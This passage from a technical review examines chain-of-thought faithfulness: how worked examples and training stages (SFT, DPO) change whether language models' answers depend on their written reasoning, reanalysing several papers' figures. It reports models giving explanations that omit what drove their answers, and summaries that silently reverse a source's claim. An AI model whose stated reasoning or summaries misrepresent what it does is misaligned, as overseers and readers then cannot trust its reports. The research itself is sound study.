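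The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in the 2024 abstract. Examples made GPT-3.5 rely more on its written steps in two logic tasks and stopped a wrong suggestion from influencing its arithmetic answers, but they did not generally weaken the direct path from prompt to answer. These results come from one model, and some of the differences between four and eight examples are small. On FOLIO, the effect of corrupting the steps differed by ten questions between the two.

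### Examples with invalid reasoning

Examples might strengthen the reasoning path just by fixing a format. If every example ends with a step that reaches a result and an answer that restates it, the model may write its own solution the same way, and an error in the last step will then carry over into the answer. Bao and colleagues' prompts partly fit this idea. For the arithmetic tasks, even the prompt without examples contained a template with numbered steps and gaps to fill. The logic prompts specified only step-by-step reasoning and a set wording for the answer, so examples had more to add. But LogiQA used the same kind of prompt as ProofWriter and FOLIO, and adding examples barely changed its reasoning path.

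A more direct way to separate format from content is to keep the examples' format but make their reasoning invalid. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) did this in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. In one of their examples, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one calculates that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 10 and 35 to get 45, and then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get the same answer, 39.

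On 800 GSM8K word problems, the model scored 48.5% with valid examples, 39.5% with invalid ones, and 15.4% with examples that showed only questions and answers. The invalid examples kept about 73% of the improvement over question-and-answer examples. The model's written reasoning looked similar after valid and invalid examples, and when its answer was right, the steps leading to it were nearly always sound.

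The invalid examples show post-hoc reasoning, because their steps do not lead to their answers. A model that copied this pattern would have written nonsense and then given an answer it had found some other way. Text-davinci-002 wrote sensible derivations instead, so it evidently took the layout and subject matter from the examples and the logic from its earlier training. Wang, Min and colleagues similarly conclude that the examples elicit a skill the model already has. However, they did not edit the model's steps, so their results can't show how strongly its answers depended on those steps.

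They also play down the remaining loss. They think a systematic difference between valid and invalid examples is unlikely, partly because the model answered 62 questions correctly only with the invalid examples. It answered 134 correctly only with the valid ones. McNemar's test on these counts gives (134 − 62)² / (134 + 62) ≈ 26, far above the 6.6 needed for significance at the 0.01 level. Valid logic in the examples did help this model, though less than one might expect.

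The relevance and order of the steps mattered more. When the steps were scrambled, accuracy dropped to 23.1%. When they concerned something unrelated (the chocolate question was paired with a solution about how many inches Patricia's hair must grow), it dropped to 11.0%, below the score for examples with no reasoning. In 15 of 20 cases that the researchers read, the model had then written its own irrelevant reasoning, about cats and dogs or passengers and buses. Bad steps probably caused many of these wrong answers, which would be evidence for the reasoning path. But the irrelevant examples also ended in answers that didn't fit their questions, and the model may have copied that mismatch directly.

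Later, stronger models were even less sensitive to invalid logic in the examples. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reused the invalid examples and found that accuracy barely changed for ChatGPT or GPT-4. With those examples, the models scored 79.2% and 89.5% on GSM8K, respectively.

### Examples that offer a shortcut

Examples can also contain a pattern that gives the answer away. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reordered the options in multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always (A). Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, summarise the result as showing that such patterns can heavily influence a model's explanations and that models systematically fail to mention them.

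This result is consistent with two paths of influence. The examples might lead the model to choose (A) first and then write steps to justify it, which would make them a common cause of the answer and the steps. Or they might bias successive steps towards (A), so that the answer follows from the steps. Macar and colleagues' experiment with hidden hints suggests that the second path occurs. An experimenter could test for it in the (A) pattern by keeping the steps and replacing the biased examples with neutral ones. If the answer stayed at (A), the influence would have passed through the text.

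Some property of the examples other than a shared answer letter must have made GPT-3.5 easier to mislead on ProofWriter and FOLIO, but Bao and colleagues' experiment doesn't identify it. Random examples can all share a letter by accident, but this becomes less likely as the number of examples grows, and the planted suggestion did the most harm with eight.

### Examples chosen because their steps mattered

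If a model copies more than the layout of its examples, examples of faithful reasoning might make its own reasoning more faithful. Ley and colleagues tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They had each model answer a set of training questions and scored every chain of thought with a version of Lanham and colleagues' truncation test, which measures how the probability of the final answer changes as the model is given more of the steps. A chain scores high if that probability stays low until late in the chain. They then used the highest-scoring chains as examples for new questions.

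The table compares the average score on new questions under four kinds of prompt. "Answers only" means examples without reasoning. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model | Task | No examples | Answers only | Random chains | Most faithful chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | AQuA | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | LogiQA | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
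| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AQuA | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | LogiQA | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | TruthfulQA | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3-8B | AQuA | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | LogiQA | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Ley and colleagues report that examples improve faithfulness but somewhat reduce accuracy, and that faithful examples help most. Their significance tests give little support to the claim about faithful examples. They tried eight ways of choosing the chains of thought used as examples, some of which sampled ten chains per question or kept only those with correct answers. Each was tested with three models on three tasks, for a total of 72 comparisons with each baseline. Compared with the prompt with no examples, 12 of the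 72 differences have a p-value below 0.05, nearly all of them for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA or GPT-3.5 on LogiQA. Compared with examples that contained only answers, five do, where chance alone would produce three or four, and in two of those five the chosen chains did worse.

The clearest gain may not reflect better reasoning either. On TruthfulQA, the most faithful examples raised GPT-4's score from 0.04 to 0.09, but its accuracy fell from 90% to 81%. GPT-4 could usually answer these questions correctly before writing any reasoning, which keeps the score near zero. A higher score can mean that a model relies more on its written steps, but it can also mean that the model was less certain at the start, so the steps were more likely to change its answer. Bentham and colleagues found a similar problem in a related measure, which tracked accuracy.

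### Whether newer models still use examples

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. They found that common evaluation software can mark right answers as wrong because it takes the last number in a response as the answer. A model prompted without examples tends to put its answer in a marked box and may write other numbers after it. Examples raised scores under this rule largely because they taught the model to finish with the answer. When the researchers scored the number in the box instead, the prompt without examples did best.

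With the corrected scoring, most of the stronger models were about as accurate with eight examples as with none, or less accurate. This held for several methods of selecting the examples. Only weak or old models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B, improved much. Examples written by DeepSeek-R1 or the large model Qwen2.5-Max worked better than the traditional ones, but seldom better than no examples.

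Cheng and colleagues then replaced half the tokens in the examples with "XXX". In most settings accuracy barely changed, and the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, sometimes did slightly better. They infer that strong models tend to ignore the examples and follow the instruction. Steady accuracy doesn't fully support that inference, because examples could change how a model reaches its answers without changing how many are right. In Bao and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5's accuracy on FOLIO fell only from 0.588 to 0.569 with two examples, while the effect of corrupting its reasoning steps nearly tripled.

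Worked examples can make reasoning models less accurate. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, by adding to each question the most similar solved problems from a collection of 114,000. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16% and three examples by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three examples lowered it by 4 to 8%. Accuracy also fell for the two models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's text, even though the examples were in the same style.

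The transcripts point to copying. One AIME problem forbids choosing a chair if both its neighbours are also chosen. The example beside it dealt with forbidden pairs, and the model solved the target problem as if no two neighbouring chairs could be chosen. (Another of the paper's illustrations is less convincing. It faults a model for carrying over a split of the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each sum to 18, when the task is to form numbers divisible by 22. If each digit appears once, divisibility by 11 requires exactly that split.)

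Examples can distort the reasoning, the answer that follows it, or both. To find out which, Wang, Liang and colleagues had the model write its exploratory passage with one example in the prompt, then deleted the example and let the model finish from the question and the passage alone. Removing the example this way raised accuracy on both benchmarks for the two models whose results they show, but accuracy stayed below the level reached without any examples.

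This comes closer to testing the examples' direct effect than Bao and colleagues' experiment, which varied the instruction's wording and the planted remark but not whether the examples were present at the answer stage. The recovered accuracy suggests that the example was influencing the answer without going through the exploratory passage. The remaining loss must have come through the passage, since nothing else from the example was left in the prompt.

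Examples can still help such models if they don't see the worked steps while solving the target question. In a longer procedure, the model compares the example with the target question, notes which techniques carry over, and then reasons from those notes without the example's solution. This raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, from 34% to 48% on the AIME, and that of the reasoning model o1-mini by 2.7 points. The procedure also gives the model several extra passes at the problem, which could account for part of the gain.

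Fu and colleagues did not test worked examples on reasoning models because DeepSeek advises against putting examples in the prompt. Their results for worked examples therefore come from GPT-3.5, which belongs to the generation of models that gained most from such examples.

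## One model before and after each training stage

Unlike worked examples, training changes the model itself. To find out what a training stage does, researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training. Bao and colleagues compared three:

- **Base:** Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters from the French company Mistral AI, after pretraining only.
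- **SFT:** the same model after supervised fine-tuning, released under the name Zephyr.
- **DPO:** the SFT checkpoint after direct preference optimisation, also released as Zephyr. It stands in for RLHF.

The base model can't follow instructions, so its prompt included four worked examples to get it to answer questions at all. The other two checkpoints received the same examples. The six tasks and the edits were the same as in the GPT-3.5 experiments.

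| Checkpoint | Reasoning path | Direct path | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.204 | 0.111 | 0.313 |
| SFT | 0.179 | 0.156 | 0.300 |
| DPO | 0.138 | 0.066 | 0.275 |

After SFT, answers depended less on the written steps and more on the instruction. After DPO, they depended less on both. Bao and colleagues regard the weaker dependence on the instruction as a benefit of DPO, in line with what people prefer. They regard the weaker dependence on the steps as a harmful side effect, and their abstract mentions only this harm.

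The experiment covers one model family and one training run per stage. McNemar's test shows whether an edit affected a given checkpoint, but not whether the difference between 0.204 and 0.179 is larger than the difference to expect between two runs of the same training.

### What each edit contributed

The averages combine six measurements, and these don't all move together.

| Edit | Base | SFT | DPO |
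|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 0.266 | 0.256 | 0.203 |
| Corrupted steps | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.072 |
| Paraphrased instruction, own steps | 0.043 | 0.119 | 0.051 |
| Paraphrased instruction, correct steps | 0.115 | 0.221 | 0.088 |
| Planted suggestion, own steps | 0.096 | 0.064 | 0.042 |
| Planted suggestion, correct steps | 0.190 | 0.219 | 0.085 |

Both edits to the reasoning steps had less effect on the answer after each stage. The direct path rose after SFT mainly because the model had become far more sensitive to paraphrases of the task. On LogiQA, paraphrasing reduced correct answers by about 1 in 600 for the base model and by 177 in 600 for the SFT checkpoint.

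By contrast, the planted suggestion's average effect with the model's own steps in place fell after SFT and again after DPO. On ProofWriter, a wrong suggestion cut the base model's accuracy from 0.510 to 0.062, but after SFT it cut accuracy only from 0.377 to 0.289. On most other tasks, the suggestion had a slightly larger effect after SFT. Its effect was significant on two tasks in the base model, on all six after SFT, and only on LogiQA after DPO.

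DPO seems to have made the model less susceptible to wrong suggestions on ProofWriter. Even when the SFT checkpoint was given correct reasoning, a wrong suggestion reduced its accuracy from 0.755 to 0.090. After DPO, accuracy fell from 0.548 to 0.348, a much smaller drop even allowing for the lower starting point. There was no such improvement on GSM8K, where the suggestion reduced accuracy with correct steps by 0.012 for the base model, 0.090 for the SFT checkpoint and 0.112 for the DPO checkpoint.

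### Tasks the models could hardly do

An edit can't remove correct answers that a model never gave. The next table shows the control accuracy, before any edit.

| Task | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.176 | 0.052 | 0.010 |
| GSM8K | 0.434 | 0.484 | 0.324 |
| ProofWriter | 0.510 | 0.377 | 0.310 |
| FOLIO | 0.422 | 0.240 | 0.397 |
| LogiQA | 0.443 | 0.460 | 0.485 |

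The base model solved 88 of 500 multiplication problems, the SFT checkpoint 26 and the DPO checkpoint five. Corrupting the written steps eliminated all 88 of the base model's correct answers, 24 of the SFT checkpoint's and three of the DPO checkpoint's. The absolute effect on accuracy therefore fell from 0.176 for the base model to 0.006 for the DPO checkpoint, although the base model and the SFT checkpoint both depended almost entirely on their steps. Five correct answers are too few to judge how much the DPO checkpoint depended on its steps. This task alone accounts for about 40% of the fall in the average effect of corrupted steps between the base model and the DPO checkpoint.

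Such small numbers also produce odd labels. On Addition, the DPO checkpoint got no sums right under the standard instruction and 17 right under a paraphrase. That gain is significant, so it counts as a direct effect of the instruction and makes the checkpoint's structure on Addition a common cause. On Multiplication, the 2024 rules classify the same checkpoint as a causal chain, the ideal structure, because correct steps produced a small gain and the instruction had no significant effect.

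The FOLIO results have a separate problem. The SFT checkpoint scored 0.490 when it wrote its steps and answer in one go, but 0.240 in the control, where it only had to finish from those same steps. That is a difference of 51 questions out of 204 before any edit. The control score is also below the third expected from guessing among three options, perhaps because the checkpoint often failed to state an option in the expected form. Effects of 0.05 or 0.08 measured from that baseline mean little.

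### The same data as relative effects

In 2025, Fu and colleagues reanalysed the three checkpoints, dividing each loss of accuracy by the starting accuracy. An asterisk marks an effect they report as significant.

| Task | Reasoning path: base | SFT | DPO | Direct path: base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100%* | 0% |
| Multiplication | 100%* | 92.3%* | 60.0% | 6.8% | 57.7%* | 60.0% |
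| GSM8K | 98.2%* | 97.1%* | 96.3%* | 2.3% | 9.5%* | 8.6% |
| ProofWriter | 32.0%* | 0% | 0% | 87.8%* | 12.0%* | 11.3% |
| FOLIO | 0% | 0% | 12.3% | 24.4% | 34.6%* | 8.6% |
| LogiQA | 9.0%* | 5% | 12.0%* | 0% | 22.8%* | 29.9%* |
| Average | 39.9% | 32.4% | 30.1% | 36.9% | 39.4% | 19.7% |

The averages change in the same directions as in 2024, and Fu and colleagues draw the same conclusions from them, but the results on individual tasks support those conclusions less well.

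On the reasoning path, most of the drop after SFT comes from ProofWriter, where corrupting the steps made the base model lose a third of its correct answers and the SFT checkpoint lose none. The further drop after DPO is only 2.3 points, and multiplication more than accounts for it because of the checkpoint with five correct answers. On FOLIO and LogiQA, the DPO checkpoint depended on its steps more than the SFT checkpoint did, though the FOLIO effect isn't significant.

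DPO's gain on the direct path is mostly an artefact of the Addition task. The planted suggestion made the base model get its only correct sum wrong and the SFT checkpoint get all 15 of its correct sums wrong, so the relative effect was 100% for both. The DPO checkpoint had no correct sums even without the suggestion, so its effect counts as zero. That change from 100% to 0% accounts for 16.7 of the 19.7 points by which the average effect fell between SFT and DPO.

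Excluding Addition, the average direct effect is about 24% for the base model, 27% after SFT and 24% after DPO. Excluding Multiplication as well, the averages are about 29%, 20% and 15%. (The paper doesn't report these averages, which are simple means of its published figures.) Whether SFT strengthened or weakened the direct path therefore depends on whether Multiplication is included, a task on which the SFT checkpoint got 26 of 500 questions right.

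One of the published figures may also be wrong. In the 2024 results, the SFT checkpoint's accuracy on ProofWriter starts at 0.377 and falls by 0.088 under the planted suggestion. That is a relative drop of 23%, but the 2025 table gives 12%. Using 23% would raise the SFT averages by two or three points but would not change the comparison much.

The count of causal chains is less clear than it looks. Fu and colleagues class three tasks as causal chains for the base model, none after SFT and one after DPO. In the 2024 paper, the counts were one, none and one, and eight of the 18 labels differ between the two papers. Dividing by accuracy doesn't explain the differences, because the labels depend on statistical significance. The reanalysis left out both the correct steps and the paraphrases of the instruction.

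The base model has two extra causal chains, on Multiplication and GSM8K, because the paraphrases were dropped. In 2024, paraphrases had significantly affected both tasks, which ruled out a causal chain, although the effect on GSM8K was only 13 questions out of 500. Much of the apparent fall from three chains to none therefore comes from the choice of edits.

### Flawless steps

Leaving out the correct steps removed the evidence that makes DPO look worst. The next table shows how often each checkpoint answered correctly when given a flawless solution.

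| Task | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.328 | 0.186 | 0.058 |
| GSM8K | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.846 |
| ProofWriter | 0.855 | 0.755 | 0.548 |

(On Addition, correct steps helped none of them, and no checkpoint got more than 3% right.)

When given the solution, the base model answered all 500 word problems correctly, but the DPO checkpoint got 77 wrong. Weak arithmetic is an unlikely reason, because the solutions already contain the result. Either the checkpoint gave a different answer from the one in the solution, or it didn't follow the answer format in the examples and the scoring missed its answer. The accuracies don't show which explanation is right.

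The relative effect has a counterpart for edits that help. Instead of dividing a loss by the starting accuracy, one can divide the gain by the room for improvement:

relative gain = (accuracy with correct steps − control accuracy) / (1 − control accuracy)

On GSM8K this gives 100% for the base model, 99% after SFT and 77% after DPO. On ProofWriter it gives 70%, 61% and 34%, and on Multiplication 18%, 14% and 5%. Neither paper reports these percentages, but they follow from the 2024 accuracies. They avoid the problem of models that have no accuracy to lose, and they fall sharply after DPO, whereas the 2025 averages barely fall.

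On ProofWriter, whether the SFT model's reasoning appears to affect its answer depends on how the reasoning is edited. Replacing the whole chain with a correct one raised accuracy by 0.378, more than in the base model, so the SFT model could use good reasoning when given it. Negating the last third of the model's own statements did not lower accuracy. Its reasoning may have been too poor for further damage to make a difference, or the earlier statements may already have settled the answer.

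The most consistent result is on GSM8K, the only mathematical task that all three checkpoints could do reasonably well. Corrupting the reasoning steps made 98%, 97% and 96% of their correct answers wrong. Neither SFT nor DPO made the model much less dependent on its written steps for this task. However, a paraphrase or a wrong suggestion did more damage after SFT than before, and DPO did little to reverse this.

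The Mistral experiment gives fair evidence that DPO made this model worse at reaching the right answer from correct reasoning, and that SFT made it more sensitive to wording. It gives only weak evidence that either stage made the model rely less on its own written steps.

### A second family that moved the other way

The 2025 paper includes another comparison of a model before and after post-training. Fu and colleagues measured the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, before training both with reinforcement learning. The tasks differ slightly from the Mistral ones, with two-digit multiplication instead of three-digit multiplication and MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, instead of GSM8K.

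| Task | Reasoning path: base | Instruct | Direct path: base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5.1% | 69.3% | 94.9% | 7.2% |
| Multiplication | 48.0% | 72.3% | 87.7% | 6.3% |
| MATH500 | 79.4% | 90.2% | 17.9% | 13.1% |
| ProofWriter | 39.3% | 49.9% | 46.8% | 11.2% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 58.1% | 18.9% | 3.8% |
| LogiQA | 12.4% | 27.3% | 69.6% | 3.1% |

The reasoning path averages 41% in the base model and 61% in the instruction-tuned model, while the direct path drops from 56% to 7%. (The base model's averages are calculated from the six tasks.) In the instruction-tuned model, the reasoning path is stronger in five of the six tasks and the direct path is weaker in all six. Fu and colleagues use these figures as starting points for their reinforcement learning results, but their general statement that instruction tuning weakens causal structure doesn't account for them.

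The paper treats everything between the two Qwen releases as a single step, so its figures can't show which part of the post-training helped. The base model may also have been at a disadvantage because the paper's standard prompts contain no worked examples. A base model that continues the text may repeat a number from the sentence "I think the answer is". The 95% effect on Addition fits that explanation. On GSM8K, the suggestion had little effect on Mistral's base model, which was given four examples of what an answer should look like.

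Even so, a model with far more post-training than its base version relied more on its reasoning steps, so supervised fine-tuning may not weaken the reasoning path in general. The content of the training data could explain the difference, since responses with worked reasoning teach something different from ordinary conversation.

### Explanations that predict behaviour

Two papers from 2026 follow other open models through their training stages, but neither edits the reasoning in the way that Bao and colleagues did. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their test has four steps:

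1. A model reads a case, such as a description of a patient, and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient has heart disease. It also explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the case and the answer without the explanation. It guesses how the first model will answer for another real patient who differs in at most two features, such as age.
3. The predictor guesses again with the explanation in view.
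4. The first model answers the second case, which shows whether the guesses were right.

The score, called normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 32B, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%. This was an improvement of 10.3 points out of a possible 28.8, which gives a score of about 36%. Across 18 models, the scores ranged from 11% to 36.5%.

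Mayne and colleagues also applied the test to checkpoints of Olmo 3, the open model family from Ettinger and colleagues. They report that faithfulness "may increase throughout post-training", a tentative finding in the opposite direction from the Mistral result.

This measure can rise without any change in the reasoning path. Mayne and colleagues randomized whether the model gave its answer or its explanation first. An explanation that comes after the answer can't have caused it, but can still describe the rule the model follows. Their main results held when they used chains of thought instead of explanations written for the user, but that test also measures the information in the text without intervening on it.

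General ability may account for some of the increase. The smallest models in the study had the least informative explanations, with Qwen 3 0.6B at 11%, and explanations from the six Qwen 3 models became steadily more informative with size. Inconsistent answers also limit how well a predictor can score. Qwen 3 32B doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, so even predicting its most likely answer every time would score only 78%. A training stage that made answers more consistent would raise this limit.

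The average also includes failures, with between about 6% and 15% of explanations misleading all five predictors. In one such case, a moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed.

### Summaries that depart from their source

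Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, use "faithful" in a third sense, to describe a model that reports what a document claims even when the model disagrees. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words, in the style of reports on large studies. The documents in each pair differ only in their central claim. One makes a claim that the model accepts, and the other makes a conflicting claim. The model summarises each document, and a judge model decides whether the summary kept the claim. A summary that keeps the claim still counts as faithful if the model adds a separate note of disagreement.

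Their main measure is a difference between two rates:

faithfulness gap = faithful summaries of accepted claims (%) − faithful summaries of conflicting claims (%)

A gap of zero means the model's own view makes no difference. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for two sizes of Tülu 3 and for Olmo 3 7B.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
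| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | – |

All three gaps at least doubled between SFT and DPO. The kind of failure also changed. Tülu 3 70B summarized safety-related documents faithfully 90.9% of the time after SFT and 36.3% after DPO. The share of summaries that reversed the source's claim without signaling it rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Visible hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%, so readers would usually have no warning that a summary was unfaithful.

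Asking for a chain of thought widened the gap for some models. For Llama 3.1 70B, a post-trained model from Meta, the gap grew from 26.1 points with a direct prompt to 40.7 points with a chain-of-thought prompt.

### Why the results can differ

The same response could do badly on one measure and well on the other two. Suppose a document claims that a useless remedy cures a disease, and a model declines to summarise it after reasoning that the claim is misinformation it shouldn't repeat. Zahraei and colleagues would count this as unfaithful to the source. But the written reasoning may well have caused the refusal, so an intervention could find a strong reasoning path. The reasoning would also help an observer predict what the model will do with similar documents, which is what Mayne and colleagues measure.

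Zahraei and colleagues classified 65% of the chains of thought from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as following this pattern, arguing that the source was misinformation and then overriding it. GPT-4o's most common faulty chains instead discussed the structure or style of the summary and never mentioned that the claim would change. Such reasoning would be poor by any of the three standards, but only an intervention could show whether the written reasoning influenced the summary.

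Subject matter can reverse the trend even within one model. Zahraei and colleagues measured how strongly each Olmo 3 7B checkpoint preferred the faithful summaries in a fixed set. On safety-related documents, the preference dipped sharply at DPO and ended lower than in the base model. On factual, mathematical and opinion documents, it ended higher. Mayne and colleagues used mostly medical, business and census data, where a model is less likely to suppress information, so an improvement on those tasks is compatible with a decline on sensitive ones.

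### What a stage comparison can isolate

A DPO checkpoint has also been through SFT, so its gap includes any effect of SFT. In Tülu 3 8B, the gap is 6.3 points after SFT and about four times as large, 26.1 points, after DPO. DPO itself therefore added 19.8 points. For Mistral, Fu and colleagues compare the DPO checkpoint's direct effect of 19.7% with the base model's 36.9%, so the difference reflects both SFT and DPO.

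To separate the contributions of SFT and DPO, Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models from Llama 3.1 8B with Tülu 3's data and procedure. SFT produced a gap of 9.7 points and DPO added 12.1, so SFT accounted for about 44% of the final gap, compared with 24% in the released 8B checkpoints. A stage's apparent share can therefore vary this much even with the same recipe. Zahraei and colleagues warn against comparing the absolute gaps of the two sets of models.

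Olmo 3's base model had already been trained on data of the kind used in post-training, so comparing it with a later checkpoint understates the effect of that data. With Zephyr and the released Tülu 3 checkpoints, each new stage changed both the data and the training objective, so comparing checkpoints can't show which of the two caused a difference.

Zahraei and colleagues kept both stages of their own training run but removed the safety data from them. On safety-related documents, faithfulness improved by 2.2 points after SFT and 7.5 after DPO, but on factual and mathematical ones it got slightly worse. These effects partly cancelled out, so the overall gap after DPO fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points.

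A second change had a much larger effect. Repeating only the DPO stage, with the preference pairs rebuilt so that faithful summaries of conflicting documents were the preferred responses, reduced the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Both runs used DPO, so about half of the gap depended on which responses were marked as better in the preference data.

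## How supervised fine-tuning can strengthen or bypass the reasoning

Mistral-7B's answers seemed to depend somewhat less on its written steps after supervised fine-tuning, while Qwen2.5-3B's answers depended more on its own steps after instruction tuning. Both outcomes are possible because a model can meet the training objective either by using the steps or by learning to predict the answer without them.

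### What the loss measures

The loss in supervised fine-tuning measures how improbable the model finds a training response, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, divide the response into written reasoning followed by an answer. The loss then has two terms:

loss = −log p(X | Z) − log p(Y | Z, X)

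Here Z includes both the question and the instruction. The reasoning term, −log p(X | Z), falls as the model gets better at writing the steps in the training data. The answer term, −log p(Y | Z, X), falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability, given both the prompt and the steps.

The answer term is the same wherever that probability comes from. Suppose the answer is yes or no, and the model adds up two pieces of evidence, q from the question and s from the steps. If the steps support the right answer, then

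p(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + s))

If an experimenter replaces the written steps with ones that support the wrong answer, s counts against the right answer, and the exponent becomes −(q − s). The table uses invented numbers to compare a model before training with two possible results of training.

| Model | q | s | Right answer, sound steps | Answer term | Right answer, misleading steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
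| Before training | 0 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 27% |
| Learns from the question | 2 | 1 | 95% | 0.05 | 73% |
| Learns from the steps | 0 | 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 5% |

Both trained models have the same loss because the steps and the answer always agree in the training data. They differ only when someone corrupts the steps. The model that learned from the question then still answers correctly 73% of the time, up from 27% before training. A researcher would conclude that its reasoning path had weakened, although the steps have kept their weight (s = 1) and the question now outweighs them. In Bao and colleagues' diagrams, which hold the question fixed, this shortcut would weaken X→Y without adding an arrow from the instruction.

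How much a model can bypass the written reasoning depends on whether the training data let it predict the answer from the question alone. It can do this if it knows the fact, if the questions contain a pattern that reveals the answer, or if it has memorised the example after several passes. A model may well recall the answer to a medical exam question, but it is much less likely to multiply two unfamiliar three-digit numbers without intermediate steps, so for multiplication the answer is easier to predict from the written steps.

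Yu and colleagues write that training on long reasoning compels a model to internalise causal structures instead of exploiting surface correlations, but the training loss doesn't guarantee this. The answer also contributes little to the loss, since a long chain may have thousands of tokens and the answer only a few. SFTKey, a method in their survey, computes the loss on the answer tokens alone so that long chains don't overshadow the conclusion. The model can still reduce that loss by predicting the answer either from the written reasoning or directly from the question.

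Supervised fine-tuning also takes every reasoning step from the training data, so the model is never trained to answer after its own mistakes, a limitation known as exposure bias. The loss therefore doesn't specify what the model should do after a corrupted step, which is the situation researchers create when they test whether the written reasoning drives the answer.

When the training responses contain no reasoning steps, the loss reduces to −log p(Y | Z), so training only teaches the model to go straight from the prompt Z to the answer Y.

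### Fine-tuning on answers alone

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied mostly this kind of training. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three kinds of question. For Llama, they used 10,178 US medical licensing exam questions from MedQA, 23,000 common-sense questions about short passages from CosmosQA, and 6,470 math word problems from GSM8K.

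The training responses for MedQA and CosmosQA contained only answers. For GSM8K, the researchers included worked steps because they struggled to improve accuracy by training on questions and answers alone. This fits the argument about the loss, since the answer to a word problem is hard to predict without working it out.

Lobo and colleagues then asked every model for a chain of thought on all three datasets and on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They repeated three of Lanham and colleagues' tests, keeping the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the chain's steps and either cutting off the rest, replacing it with dots or having a model reword it. They counted how often the answer matched the one given after the full chain.

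One question describes a 16-year-old girl who hurt her wrist in a fall and whose X-rays look normal. GPT-3.5, after fine-tuning on MedQA, wrote four reasoning steps and recommended a thumb cast and new X-rays in two weeks. It made the same recommendation when it had only the first step, which restates the symptoms, and when dots replaced the other three. By these tests, the last three steps did not affect the answer.

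Such matches generally became more common in Llama after fine-tuning on MedQA or CosmosQA. The finding held on CosmosQA and the two medical datasets when Lobo and colleagues varied how many weights the training could adjust. Fine-tuning made little difference to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the paper's main result, an average fall in faithfulness across four datasets, comes mainly from Llama, the smallest model. The researchers suggest that this is because larger models need smaller changes to their weights to learn a new task. But even before fine-tuning, GPT-4's answers changed little when most of the steps were missing, so its faithfulness had less room to fall.

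In the paraphrase test, rewording the steps changed Llama's answer more often, on average, after the same fine-tuning. Lobo and colleagues count this as a further loss of faithfulness, since the answer should depend on the steps' logic, not their wording. But a model that ignored its steps would not react to rewording. Llama may have become less dependent on the content of its steps but more sensitive to their wording, or its answers may have become less stable in general.

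Fine-tuning also made the steps worse. In one MedQA case, a man who wears contact lenses has a painful eye and blurred vision. The original Llama worked through his history in six steps and concluded that he had herpes simplex keratitis, but then gave herpes zoster keratitis as its final answer. After fine-tuning on CosmosQA, the model wrote ten steps that mostly repeated that the patient had pain and blurry vision and needed immediate attention, and it again gave herpes zoster keratitis as its final answer.

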